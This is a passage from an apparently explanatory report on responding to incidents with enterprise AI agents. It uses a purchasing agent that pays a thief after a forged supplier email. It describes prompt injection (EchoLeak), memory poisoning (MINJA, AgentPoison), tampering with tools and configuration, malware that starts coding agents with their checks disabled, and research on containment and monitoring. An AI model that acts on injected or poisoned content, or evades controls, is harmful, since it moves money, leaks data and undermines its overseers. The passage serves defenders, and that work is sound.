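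If no one accepts the agent by the deadline, the firm should retire it. The CISO or another executive can sponsor it for the few weeks this takes, because someone has to decide what to delete, what to keep and whom to tell. Disabling the agent does not retire it, because an administrator using Microsoft's tools could re-enable its identity with one click and restore whatever permissions it had when its sponsor left.

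## What should an incident plan for agents contain before anything goes wrong?

A responder can learn from the registry what an agent holds and who owns it. An incident plan sets out what to do with that information, in what order, and who decides. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, write that very few security teams have a documented response for incidents specific to AI. They are consultants at Deloitte Italy and give no figure, but others see the same gap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks developing AI incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among its proposals.

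### The common core of a playbook

A hijack, a runaway and a delegation chain compromise call for different first moves, but the playbooks for all three need the same seven parts. For the purchasing agent, they might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Bank details change without a phone check; orders or payments reach twice the usual daily number; a credential appears from an unfamiliar address; an employee reports odd behaviour |
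| Severity | Highest score on a short impact scale |
| Decision-maker | Duty responder may stop the agent; sponsor and technical owner decide on restarting it |
| Evidence | Logs from all four places, supplier memory, mail index, workspace, instructions, model version |
| Containment | Which credential to cancel first, where, and how |
| Recovery test | Forged mails and ordinary invoices, run through a test copy |
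| Closure | Old credentials refused, false data gone from every store, warehouse and finance working normally, follow-up tasks assigned |

The plan's trigger should be something a person or monitor can observe, and it shouldn't presume an attacker. According to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Gartner analyst Craig Porter told a 2026 security conference that companies' own agents now commonly cause unintended events that security teams have to manage. If the plan starts only when someone suspects an intrusion, nobody will use it for a runaway such as the nightly valve orders.

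Meghnagi and colleagues describe how to rate an incident's severity with a method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Responders score the incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five categories: the AI's functioning, the integrity and confidentiality of data, availability, reputation and finance, and the effort of repair. The incident's overall severity is the highest score rather than the average, so low scores in some categories can't hide a serious problem in another. For example, two stolen payments of €450 might score 1 for finance, while false bank details in the supplier memory score 3 for data, which makes the overall severity 3.

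Meghnagi and colleagues also want responders to count what the agent could have reached as well as what it did. That is sensible, but together with the highest-score rule it could make almost every incident critical, since most useful agents can reach something important. A firm could instead use what the agent can reach to decide how quickly to contain it, and the harm already done to decide how many people to wake.

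The recovery test is harder for an agent than for ordinary software because the same forged mail may work once and fail the next time. If an attack still succeeds one time in ten after the repair, there is about a 12% chance that twenty attempts in a row will all fail and the agent will look safe. The engineer should repeat each attack many times and also test the safeguards outside the model, such as a payment service that refuses new bank details until a person has phoned the supplier. The test should also include ordinary invoices, because a change to the instructions that blocks forged mail may also block real invoices.

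The plan should state the conditions for closing an incident, because otherwise people tend to close it when they get tired of it. One condition should be that someone has confirmed that each service refuses the old credential, which is better evidence than a note that an administrator cancelled it.

### Who may stop an agent

Suppose an analyst on the night shift notices at 01:40 that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the payment run starts at 02:00. Pritchard is asleep, her deputy is on a flight and the engineer doesn't answer. Even if the analyst is sure the agent should stop, they may leave it running for fear of being blamed for unpaid suppliers. They may also lack the necessary rights in the cloud account, and the payment service may refuse instructions from a caller it doesn't know.

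None of this can be fixed in twenty minutes, so the firm has to grant the authority in writing beforehand, give the duty responder a working emergency account, and register that role with the outside companies. For tests of agents' hacking abilities, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a stop rule within the operator's reach and a predefined process for pausing, notification, containment and evidence, with responsibilities assigned to both the laboratory and the vendor.

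The authority could work as follows:

| Decision | Who may take it alone | Whom they inform |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool or credential | Duty responder, sponsor or technical owner | The other two |
| Stop the agent | Duty responder, sponsor or technical owner | The other two, the warehouse and finance |
| Stop every agent on the platform | Incident lead or CISO | All sponsors |
| Restart the agent | Nobody; sponsor and technical owner must agree | Incident lead |

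The duty responder should try the owners first if there is time, because Pritchard may know that the supplier really has changed banks. But the plan needs to limit these attempts, perhaps to one call per person, before the responder acts. When the next action is irreversible and minutes away, the responder can act first and call afterwards. The policy should also protect a responder who stops an agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the responder may hesitate next time, which usually does more harm than paying invoices a day late.

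Some stops should trigger without a person. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control. The paper deals with catastrophes on a national or global scale, but a daily payment cap would serve the same purpose here.

### CoSAI's response framework

The most detailed public template is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The coalition has more than 40 industry partners, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The framework covers the AI-specific parts of incident response and relies on existing guidance for the rest.

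CoSAI's framework attaches AI tasks to each of the six functions in NIST's current guidance. Under Govern, an organisation decides who may put a new model into production. Under Identify, it lists its models, prompts, data and connections, and under Protect it restricts access and filters inputs and outputs. Detect covers monitoring. Respond includes swapping in a safe earlier version and revoking leaked keys, and Recover includes rebuilding from trusted copies and testing them before release. The framework's more detailed workflow follows the four phases of NIST's 2012 edition, although CoSAI describes that sequence as superseded. The difference matters little in practice because the tasks are the same.

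A greater difficulty for Pritchard's firm is that many of the tasks suit a company that trains models. The firm rents its model, so it can't copy or retrain it. It can record the model's name and version, and ask the provider before an incident what records the provider keeps and whom to call.

CoSAI wants each playbook to cover the incident type, detection, triage and severity, containment, eradication and recovery, and a communication plan. The list has no separate entry for the decision-maker, evidence or closure. Roles appear instead in a sample responsibility matrix, which has columns for an incident commander, an AI engineer, legal and compliance, and communications. The engineer takes a model offline, the commander is accountable, and legal staff advise. Neither the agent's sponsor nor its technical owner has a column, although CoSAI elsewhere asks organisations to record an owner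 for every model in production. An organisation that copied the matrix could stop the purchasing agent without consulting the one person who knows which suppliers are due to be paid.

The sample playbooks are in CACAO, a standard format for response procedures that software can read and run. A CACAO playbook is a file of linked steps. A step can run a command, ask a person to do something, call another playbook, run several steps at once or choose a branch based on a condition. For the purchasing agent, a playbook could cancel all five credentials at once and then ask the analyst to ring the payment service. The format also supports digital signatures, which matter because anyone who could alter the file could switch off the firm's agents or remove a step from the response.

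CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection first checks for an injected instruction, then responds according to its source. It suspends the session if a user typed the instruction, and disables the agent if the instruction came from the agent's configuration. If the instruction came from retrieved content, the playbook filters or removes the content, alerts the security team and logs the incident. The forged supplier mail would probably count as retrieved content, so the agent would keep running with its payment token, and with the false bank details still in its memory.

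The sample also can't run as it stands, because it uses a "decision" step and an "incident-response" playbook type, and neither appears in the lists of CACAO steps and types that CoSAI gives a few pages earlier. The sample is better read as a sketch of the logic.

The six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two kinds of attack on an agent's memory, poisoned search data, and the theft of cloud credentials. None is dedicated to a runaway agent or a compromised delegation chain. CoSAI's list of incident types does include a "rogue" agent that takes unexpected actions, but its example is a system that closes a curtain when someone says thanks. The playbook for stolen cloud credentials comes closest to covering delegation, and a firm could adapt it.

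No later version appears to fill these gaps. The Coalition for Secure AI announced research on agent identity in early May 2026, and its posts up to July include the shared-responsibility framework but no revised response framework. The shared-responsibility framework doesn't settle who inside a firm may stop its agent.

### What the logs have to record

To find out why the agent paid a thief, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened from records. Running the agent again won't do, because the model may behave differently on the same input. CoSAI lists twelve fields:

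| Use | Fields |
|---|---|
| What happened | Time, prompt, output, tool calls, retrieved documents |
| Who and what was involved | User or machine identity, model and version, session or trace number |
| Signs of misuse | Token usage (the amount of text processed), response time, confidence score, drift from normal behaviour |

A trace number links all the steps of one piece of work, even across different systems. Meghnagi and colleagues rightly stress this, since each step of an attack on several agents can look harmless by itself. But a trace number alone would not solve Pritchard's case. The forged mail arrives during one run of the agent and the payment goes out during another, perhaps days later, so the two have different trace numbers and only the supplier memory links them. Every memory entry should therefore include its source and the trace number of the run that wrote it.

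The twelve fields need three additions for an agent with delegated authority. The identity field holds a user or a machine, but the log should record both the payment sub-agent and Pritchard, on whose behalf it acted, because an investigator needs both. The log should also identify the credential used, without containing the credential itself, so that responders can find everything else a thief did with it. When a person approved an action, the log should keep what the approval screen displayed, since a screen like Pritchard's may omit the bank details.

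An organisation can't always collect all this. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) notes that some agent software lets outsiders see the agent's actions but little of its planning. That is a reason to ask about logs before buying. The logs contain personal and confidential text, so they need strict access controls and an agreed retention period. They should go to a system where the agent can't change or delete them.

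An incident can leave a large number of events to reconstruct. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites a report from Hugging Face, the AI hosting company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, that it used its own AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events. This is the company's own account, and the incident is still under investigation. Meghnagi and colleagues write that a commercial model used for this work may refuse to analyse the attacker's text because its safeguards treat the text as a harmful request. They advise arranging access to another model in an isolated environment before an incident.

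### Copying evidence and stopping harm

CoSAI's containment advice depends on how the system is built. For a plain language model, responders tighten the filters on input and output. If the system has a memory, they reset it, isolate sessions and purge the conversation history. If the system searches a store of documents, they quarantine the suspect source. For an agent, they disable tools and tighten its permissions. For an agent with a document store, they combine these measures.

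The purchasing agent has a memory, so responders would purge it. But the same part of the framework calls for forensic copies before containment, including the state of the search index. Purging first would destroy the record of when the false bank details arrived and which email they came from, but copying could take an hour, and the next payment run might be twenty minutes away.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers attacks that stay hidden in an agent until something triggers them, and it puts the steps in a different order. Responders first revoke credentials, block outgoing connections, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines, even if they don't yet know the cause. They preserve the logs and record the agent's whole configuration only after that.

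The conflict largely disappears once responders distinguish measures that remove the agent's authority from measures that change its data. Cancelling a payment token leaves the supplier memory as it was, while purging the memory does not. For the purchasing agent, a workable order would be:

1. Note the time and cancel the credential that can do the most harm, here the payment token, after recording its identifier. Then disable the order secret and block the agent's outgoing connections.
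2. Pause the timer and the running processes. Don't switch the server off yet, because whatever the agent is holding in working memory would be lost.
3. Make the supplier memory, mail index and workspace read-only, and copy them with the logs, instructions, tool settings and model version. Record a hash of each copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. Cancel the remaining credentials.
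5. Remove the false data and rebuild the agent, working from the copies to find what else needs cleaning.

This departs from CoSAI's literal advice, since some containment comes before the copy, but it serves CoSAI's stated purpose of containing the incident without destroying evidence. CoSAI's own playbook for memory attacks calls for a similar sequence of isolating the session, sending analysts a snapshot of the memory, and deleting entries only after they have examined it.

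Responders need their own access to the memory vendor's service for step 3. If they can reach it only with the agent's credentials, they won't be able to investigate after blocking the agent.

Sometimes even a pause takes too long. If the agent is sending money, publishing confidential files, deleting records or creating new accounts, responders should use the fastest stop they have, including cutting the server's power, and accept the loss of whatever was in working memory. The damage done each minute depends on the agent's speed and limits, which matter most in a runaway. But if an auditor finds the false details at ten in the morning and the next payment run is at two the next morning, responders have time to copy everything first, provided someone has blocked payments to that supplier.

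Preparation can make most of these choices easier. If logs are sent off the agent's server as the agent writes them and the memory vendor takes nightly snapshots, a hard stop loses at most a few hours of notes.

### A containment ladder

Responders often have to act on a suspicion. A full stop every time would make the agent useless, and people would start to ignore the triggers. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the bank Barclays, propose four levels of containment, with termination as a last resort. They argue that an abrupt stop can do damage of its own, for example when a trading agent halts halfway and leaves a position exposed. Applied to the purchasing agent, the ladder would look like this:

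| Level | What changes | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent carries on, with more logging and human checks on risky actions | Pritchard approves every payment |
| Planning block | The agent finishes its current task but starts nothing new | Tonight's payment run finishes; no new orders |
| Tool restriction | The agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions | It looks up prices but can't pay or change suppliers' details |
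| Isolation | The agent runs in a closed environment with simulated tools | It "pays" a test service while analysts watch |
| Full stop | Nothing runs and no credential works | Staff order and pay by hand |

The ladder is useful mainly because it makes the engineer build the intermediate controls in advance. Setting up read-only access to the order system is easy in a quiet week but nearly impossible during an incident at night. Isolation takes the most work because somebody has to build a test service that responds realistically.

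The playbook should name the starting level for each trigger, so that responders don't have to work up from the lowest one. Unusual delivery dates might justify closer monitoring, while an unexplained change of bank details should lead straight to tool restriction. A planning block would be a poor choice for the forged mail, because it lets the current task finish, and that task might be the payment to the thief. Wang and colleagues add that a restriction on a parent agent may have to extend to its sub-agents. If the main agent loses its payment tool but the payment sub-agent keeps its own token, payments can still go out.

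The evaluation of MI9 used generated logs rather than working agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote scenarios from industries such as pharmaceuticals and finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and another instance of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results. Over 1,033 scenarios, MI9 had a detection rate of 99.81%, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools. But MI9 scored only 0.578 for intervening before a violation was complete, so a large share of the attempts succeeded even in simulation. The two combinations of existing tools scored 0.116 and 0.020.

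The mix of scenarios also makes the figures less relevant to an agent like Pritchard's. Only nine scenarios involved an escalation of privileges, one of the main risks MI9 is meant to address, while 148 involved extracting private training data from a model. The published results don't separate the levels of containment, so they give no reason to prefer tool restriction to isolation. They also don't show how long a real service takes to withdraw a tool, how much harm a mistaken restriction does, or whether staff would choose the right level at night. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs to be validated in live operations and that attackers might target it. The ladder is a reasonable design, but it is supported more by argument than by evidence.

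### A test of agents that respond to their own incidents

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) gave working agents written rules for responding to incidents. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers a check, the condition that counts as an incident, and the remedy. For example, after the agent runs code, it checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, confirms that no others remain and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

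They tested three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated environment, and one that uses a web browser. The browser agent caused incidents in 47 tasks, detected 44 of them and remedied 43. The agent in the simulated environment detected all 143 of its incidents and remedied 134. Detection took about 7 to 12 seconds on average and the remedy another 11 to 26, depending on the agent. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. They raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks.

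When Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedies and left the agent to work out its own, it succeeded much less often and took longer, which supports deciding on a playbook's steps in advance. In 18 of the 25 risk categories for the code agent, they counted no remedies because the incidents were irreversible, and the agent could only try to prevent a repeat. AIR checks for harm after the tool has run, so it would detect a harmful payment a few seconds after the money had left.

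The results don't carry over directly to the pump firm. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, but a real attack comes without a description. The agent also detected and repaired its own incidents. This may work for an accidental error, but in a hijack it would mean relying on the model that the attacker has just manipulated. The study had no human responders, no outside companies to ring and no credentials to cancel, so it didn't test the parts of a plan that depend on people.

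### Exercises and measures

An organisation has to test those parts itself. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario, along with hands-on drills, organisation-wide simulations and mock attacks. It gives no evidence for the quarterly interval. A firm with one small agent could probably manage with two exercises a year and another whenever the agent gets a new tool.

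The night-shift scenario would make a good tabletop exercise for the purchasing agent. The organiser tells the analyst that it is 01:40 and nobody is answering, then watches how the analyst responds. The exercise would probably reveal mundane problems, such as an expired emergency password or a payment service whose night line accepts calls only from Pritchard. In a drill, staff then repeat the response on a test copy of the agent and actually cancel its test credentials.

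Dehghantanha proposes time to contain as a measure of an agent system's security, and Meghnagi and colleagues suggest reporting average detection and containment times for each scenario. For an agent, it helps to divide containment further:

- Time to detect runs from the first harmful action until somebody recognises it.
- Time to stop runs from the decision to act until the agent's last action.
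- Time to revoke runs from the same decision until every service refuses the agent's credentials.

Suppose the organiser plants false bank details in the test copy at 10:00. The analyst notices at 10:25 and decides to stop the agent at 10:29, and its last action is at 10:31. But at 10:20 the agent obtained a one-hour mail token that nobody can cancel early. Measured from the decision, the time to stop is two minutes and the time to revoke is 51. Until the token expired at 11:20, a thief with a copy could still have read Pritchard's mail. A single figure for containment would have hidden this gap. After the drill, the engineer's task is to shorten the life of the mail tokens or find a way to block them sooner.

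Staff should time how long revocation takes by presenting each old credential to the service that used to accept it, as they would before closing a real incident. They should report the slowest result as well as the average, because a thief needs only one forgotten credential. Finally, the organiser can give the logs to a colleague who missed the drill and ask which mail led to which payment. If the colleague can't tell, the firm should improve its logs before trying to respond faster.

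## How should responders deal with a hijacked agent?

Hijacks that look the same from outside can need different repairs. Pritchard's agent might pay a thief because of an email it has just read, false bank details it saved to memory last week, or a change someone made to its tools or standing instructions. Deleting the email won't remove a false memory entry or repair an altered tool, so responders have to stop the agent and then find out how the attacker got in.

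### Three routes to a hijack

Malicious text in the current input affects an agent only while the agent is reading it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. Copilot can search an organisation's mail and documents for its user. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an outsider's email could make Copilot retrieve confidential material and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe, without the user doing anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Customers couldn't have repaired Copilot themselves, so they had to rely on Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in its own service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

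Poisoned memory lasts longer because the agent saves the attacker's content and uses it in later runs. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Pritchard's case. On 30 May an agent reads a supplier's onboarding document, where an attacker has planted a payment instruction valid until 30 June. The agent saves the instruction without its expiry date. On 13 July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account, although nothing in that day's input is malicious.

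The third route is to alter the agent's tools or configuration. In July 2025 an attacker used an overly powerful access token to plant an instruction in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The instruction, which was to delete local files and cloud resources, went out in an official release. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, determined that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. It revoked the token, removed the content and released a new version. The hijack failed, but the response was right for this route, because removing the text alone would have left the attacker able to put it back.

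Changes to an agent's configuration can also survive a clean-up. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 software packages and added commands to coding agents' start-up settings. The commands ran at the start of each session, and clearing the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed them.

### Telling the routes apart

Responders can usually identify how the agent was hijacked by tracing the content of the harmful action back to its source. For a redirected payment, they search the records of the run that made the payment for the thief's account number.

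| Where the account number appears | Likely route | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| An email or document the agent read during that run | Malicious text in the current input | Whether the agent also saved it to memory |
| A memory entry, but nothing else the agent read | Poisoned memory | The run that wrote the entry, and what it had read |
| The standing instructions, a tool description or a settings file | Altered configuration | Who changed it, when, and with which account |
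| The payment service's log, but not the agent's tool call | Altered tool | The code between the agent and the payment service |

If the number doesn't appear in any of these places, the model may have made it up, and there may be no attacker. Responders shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation, because the same model would produce that explanation from the same poisoned text.

The routes often combine. The forged supplier email reaches Pritchard's agent as current input and then becomes a memory entry. Responders who look no further than the memory entry will miss the email. It also sits in the mail index, where the agent could find it again and save the same false details.

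To tell whether the agent's instructions, tool descriptions or settings have changed, the engineer needs an approved copy to compare them with. That copy must be kept somewhere the agent can't write to.

The engineer can also test a suspicion on an isolated copy of the agent with a simulated payment service. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that most responses corrupted by a poisoned entry became clean once the researchers removed the entry from what the agent retrieved. The engineer could run the payment task ten times with the suspect entry and ten times without it. If the agent pays the thief only when the entry is present, the entry is a cause, though there may be others.

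Sometimes all three checks find nothing because the attacker is running the agent directly. In August 2025 attackers put malware into Nx, a set of software development tools. The malware collected credentials from developers' machines. It also looked for installed AI coding agents and tried to start them with their permission checks switched off, to help find sensitive files. In such a case, responders can find what started the agent in the machine's own records. The fix is to clean the machine and replace every credential on it.

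### The playbook for a redirected payment

Suppose the forged email arrives on 3 March and appears to come from a supplier called Keller. At 02:00 on 11 March the agent pays two Keller invoices of €450 each to the thief. On the morning of 13 March the real Keller rings to ask for its money. The next payment run is at 02:00 on 14 March.

| Step | For the purchasing agent | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
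| 1. Cut outward actions | Cancel the payment token, disable the order secret, block outgoing mail | Each service refuses a test request |
| 2. Pursue the money | Ask the bank to recall both payments; block the thief's account in every payment system the firm uses | The bank confirms the request, and the blocks work |
| 3. Capture state | Copy the stores, instructions, tool settings and logs | Someone has checked the copies |
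| 4. Find the first hostile input | Search the copies for the account number, the sender and similar wording | No earlier match turns up |
| 5. Trace affected actions | List what the agent has done since that input | Each action is confirmed harmless, reversed or written off |
| 6. Repair | Remove the email, clean the memory, restore altered settings, require a phone check for new bank details | Searches find the false details only in the evidence copies |
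| 7. Test | Send forged mails and ordinary invoices to a test copy | The safeguards hold over many attempts |
| 8. Restore access in stages | Return price lookups first and automatic payments last | The agent has its normal access, under closer monitoring |

The second step is the most urgent one after the agent has stopped, though it is missing from most descriptions of AI incidents. A bank is more likely to recover a payment in the first hours than after a week of investigation, and finance can ring the bank while the engineer copies the memory. Finance also needs the thief's account number because people may have copied it. If a clerk has pasted Keller's "new" details into a spreadsheet, the firm could pay the thief again even with the agent switched off.

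Responders looking for the first hostile input should check emails that arrived before the one containing the account number. An attacker may have written earlier, perhaps on 24 February, asking the assistant to treat a new address as Keller's. That email would contain no bank details, but it could explain why the agent accepted the later one. The date of the first hostile input determines which snapshots are safe and how many of the agent's actions need checking.

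To trace the affected actions, responders can review what the agent has done since the first hostile input, starting with payments and emails that used the false details. They can then check other actions from any run in which the agent read the hostile mail, because the same text might have contained other instructions, such as to forward a contract. They need to check only a sample of the remaining actions. Responders should compare the agent's log with those of the payment service, order system and mail service, because an attacker who controlled the agent would have found those logs harder to alter. If a hijacked run exposed a credential, they also need to trace how the thief used it elsewhere.

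### Cleaning the supplier memory

By 13 March the supplier memory contains more than one false entry:

- 3 March: the agent saves Keller's false account number from the forged email.
- 6 March: it writes a weekly summary, using the false entry and three instructions that Pritchard typed that day. Apart from the summary, the instructions exist only in the logs.
- 9 March: it turns part of the summary into a rule that it should pay Keller to the new account without asking again.
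- 10 March: it records that another supplier now delivers on Thursdays. This is true and has nothing to do with Keller.

The responder has three choices:

| Choice | What it loses or leaves behind | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 3 March entry | Loses nothing genuine, but the summary and the rule still contain the thief's account | The source of each entry |
| Delete everything derived from it | Loses Pritchard's three instructions until someone restores them from the logs | Which entries each summary and rule drew on |
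| Restore the snapshot from the night of 2 March | Loses every genuine note since then, including the new delivery day | Dated snapshots, and evidence that the first hostile input came later |

Deleting only the original entry is the worst choice here, because the agent would probably pay the thief again. To measure how often derived material outlives its source, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted or corrected items in six existing memory systems, or changed the tools behind them. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected material remained available to the agent, and more than 92% of later actions still used invalid information. They tested ordinary updates rather than attacks, but a summary keeps a thief's account number just as it keeps an outdated one.

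They propose withdrawing everything derived from the bad source before starting repairs, then rebuilding what still has good support and returning each item only after checking it. For the purchasing agent, the engineer would withdraw the entry, the summary and the rule together, rewrite the summary from Pritchard's instructions, and drop the rule. The note about Thursday deliveries would stay in use throughout.

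Withdrawing items reduced the exposure to zero in the experiments, but only because Zhao and colleagues assumed complete records of which items had influenced which. Rebuilding was much less successful. After deletions, the method restored 22.4% of the items it tried to preserve on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Even an attempt to repair everything restored 24.6% and 5.5%. A responder should therefore expect to lose some useful notes and tell Pritchard which ones.

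Restoring a snapshot makes sense if the memory has no record of what each summary drew on, but it only works if a snapshot predates the false entry. If the memory vendor keeps seven nightly snapshots, the oldest one available on 13 March is from the night of 6 March, when the memory already contained the false entry and the summary. The firm should keep snapshots for as long as a false entry could go unnoticed, which for supplier payments might be a full billing cycle. The agent's own credentials must not allow it to delete the snapshots.

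*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the whole memory each time the agent writes to it. A responder could then restore the memory to its state before the forged entry, but would still lose everything written afterwards. Existing products offer less. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit covers a single session and doesn't restore memory shared across sessions, while Google's Vertex AI keeps a separate history for each memory entry. None of these tools can take back a payment the agent has made. An organisation should find out which kind of recovery its agent supports before an incident.

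The latent-compromise paper warns against restoring a memory database without knowing what is in it. It recommends rebuilding memories and search indexes from records with a known origin, and preventing other agents from copying contaminated data back into the clean store. For Pritchard, that means removing the forged email from the mailbox and the mail index before the agent reads either again. Otherwise the agent could recreate the 3 March entry within minutes.

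### MINJA, AgentPoison and CoSAI's playbooks

AgentPoison (2024) is one of two experiments behind much of the concern about poisoned memory. It placed malicious examples directly in an agent's memory or document store, designed so that the agent would retrieve them when a request contained a certain trigger. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the attack had a success rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned.

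MINJA (2025), short for Memory Injection Attack, didn't need direct access to the agent's memory store. The attacker used the agent like any other user and sent harmless-looking requests that led it to save misleading reasoning in its memory. When another user later asked about the same patient or product, the agent retrieved that reasoning as an example to follow. The researchers tested this on agents that worked with medical records, recommended products and answered general questions. These were experiments, although the Coalition for Secure AI lists them as "real world cases".

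For an attack like AgentPoison, responders need to know who could write to the store, including the vendor's staff and any scheduled imports. For one like MINJA, they need the conversation logs of everyone who shares the agent's memory. A supplier who can email Pritchard's agent is in a similar position to a MINJA attacker, because the agent itself writes to the store.

CoSAI has a sample playbook for each attack. The MINJA playbook starts when monitoring software flags suspicious reasoning in a new memory entry. Responders then isolate the session, and analysts examine the memory before anyone deletes an entry. If the attack affected the agent's planning, responders reset or retrain the agent. In the AgentPoison playbook, responders also monitor what the agent retrieves, quarantine the suspect records, have a person review them, and update the search index after the purge.

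Neither playbook has a step for finding summaries or rules derived from a poisoned entry. Analysts who followed the MINJA playbook on 13 March could delete the 3 March entry and close the incident with the thief's account still in two other places. The playbooks also have no step for tracing the agent's past actions, and both end immediately if the detector finds nothing suspicious. In Pritchard's case, the first warning was a phone call from an unpaid supplier. CoSAI's general workflow calls for attempts to reproduce the attack and a phased return to service. An organisation that adopts either playbook should add both, along with steps for finding derived summaries and rules and for tracing the agent's past actions.

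### How well memory repair works

The newest experiments suggest that poisoning an agent's memory is still fairly easy and that cleaning it is unreliable. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, including GPT-5.5. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. When a user then asked the agent to correct its memory, it removed the poison and kept every necessary genuine entry in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. These figures apply only once the attacker's content has reached the agent, and a model judged most of the outcomes, agreeing with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Even so, the results are a good reason not to leave the cleaning to the hijacked agent. The choice of memory system also changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points, which is a reason to compare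 repair rates before buying one.

Poisoned memory entries are easier to find by checking where they came from than by inspecting their text. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven recovery procedures against 30 malicious entries. The score combined removing the poison, keeping useful entries and preventing the poison from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. This isn't surprising, because a false bank account looks like any other. The best procedure cleared only four of the five types of poison, and failed when the false information was mixed into a legitimate entry. The test also used the developers' own memory format, which records the source of each entry.

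*MemAudit* (2026) tries to find poisoned memory entries without such labels. It ranks entries by how much they influenced the harmful result and how unusual they look. Removing the highest-ranked entries substantially reduced the success of MINJA attacks. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included an adapted version of MemAudit in a comparison, where it removed only 31.1% of the faulty entries.

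The comparison by Wang and colleagues covers the responder's choices most directly. They created 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with at least one faulty memory that had already led to a wrong answer. Their own method traces what each faulty memory influenced, deletes it and repeats only the affected work that the final answer depends on.

| Repair | Corrected the answer | Corrected cases that failed again | Genuine entries kept |
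|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Have a model review and repair the run | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Trace and repeat the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Trace, then repeat nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

Repeating nearly every step took about four times as many calls to the model, but the extra calls are probably worth it for an agent that pays invoices. Most of the failures that recurred were due to outdated entries rather than planted ones.

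The results are less informative about derived memories than the method's design suggests. The software found independent support for 141 of 143 candidates and quarantined none. It counts an entry as supported if one unaffected source backs any part of it, so it would probably keep the 6 March summary, including the thief's account number, because Pritchard's genuine instructions back other parts. A responder should instead require independent evidence for the account number itself, such as a call to Keller on a phone number the firm already had. Wang and colleagues also told the software which entries were faulty, which a real responder would have to discover, and ran each configuration only once.

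A newer paper, *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories and reinforcing harmless ones. This might suit an agent that remembers people's tastes, because losing a genuine memory is a nuisance and keeping a false one does little damage. It is a poor fit for bank details, which the agent should not use until someone has confirmed them.

### Testing and restoring access

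After the repair, the engineer should ask the test copy where it would pay Keller and also search the stores directly for the thief's account number. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* explains that an agent's failure to retrieve information is weak evidence that the information is gone, because surviving fragments can still reveal it when a model receives them directly.

The tests should also record which safeguard stopped each forged email. The latent-compromise paper distinguishes between an agent that recognises an attack, one that refuses the instruction, an outside control that blocks the action, and a system that recovers without loss. Only the last two remain reliable when the model or its memory is compromised. The engineer can check the payment service without involving the model by submitting a payment with altered bank details to a test version of the service.

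The paper recommends replacing credentials, checking the outside controls and running harmless test cases before returning an agent's access step by step. Once Pritchard and the engineer have agreed to the restart, the purchasing agent's return could look like this:

| From | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Read mail and look up prices | Forged test mails don't change any supplier's bank details |
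| 18 March | Prepare orders for Pritchard to approve | She finds no unexplained orders for three working days |
| 23 March | Prepare payments for finance to release | Finance has checked forty payments against confirmed bank details and found no errors |
| 7 April | Pay up to €500 to accounts that haven't changed | None; new bank details always need a phone check |

The conditions matter more than the dates, because a firm with few invoices would need longer to reach forty payments. The engineer should issue a new credential only when a stage requires it, so the agent has no payment token before 23 March. If the false account number reappears at any stage, the agent should go back to looking up prices while responders search for the copy they missed.

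## How should responders deal with an agent that runs out of control without an attacker?

In a runaway, the harm comes from the agent's own task, data and permissions. Responders still have to stop the agent first, but after that their work differs from the response to a hijack because there is no forged email to find or outsider to lock out.

### Three kinds of runaway

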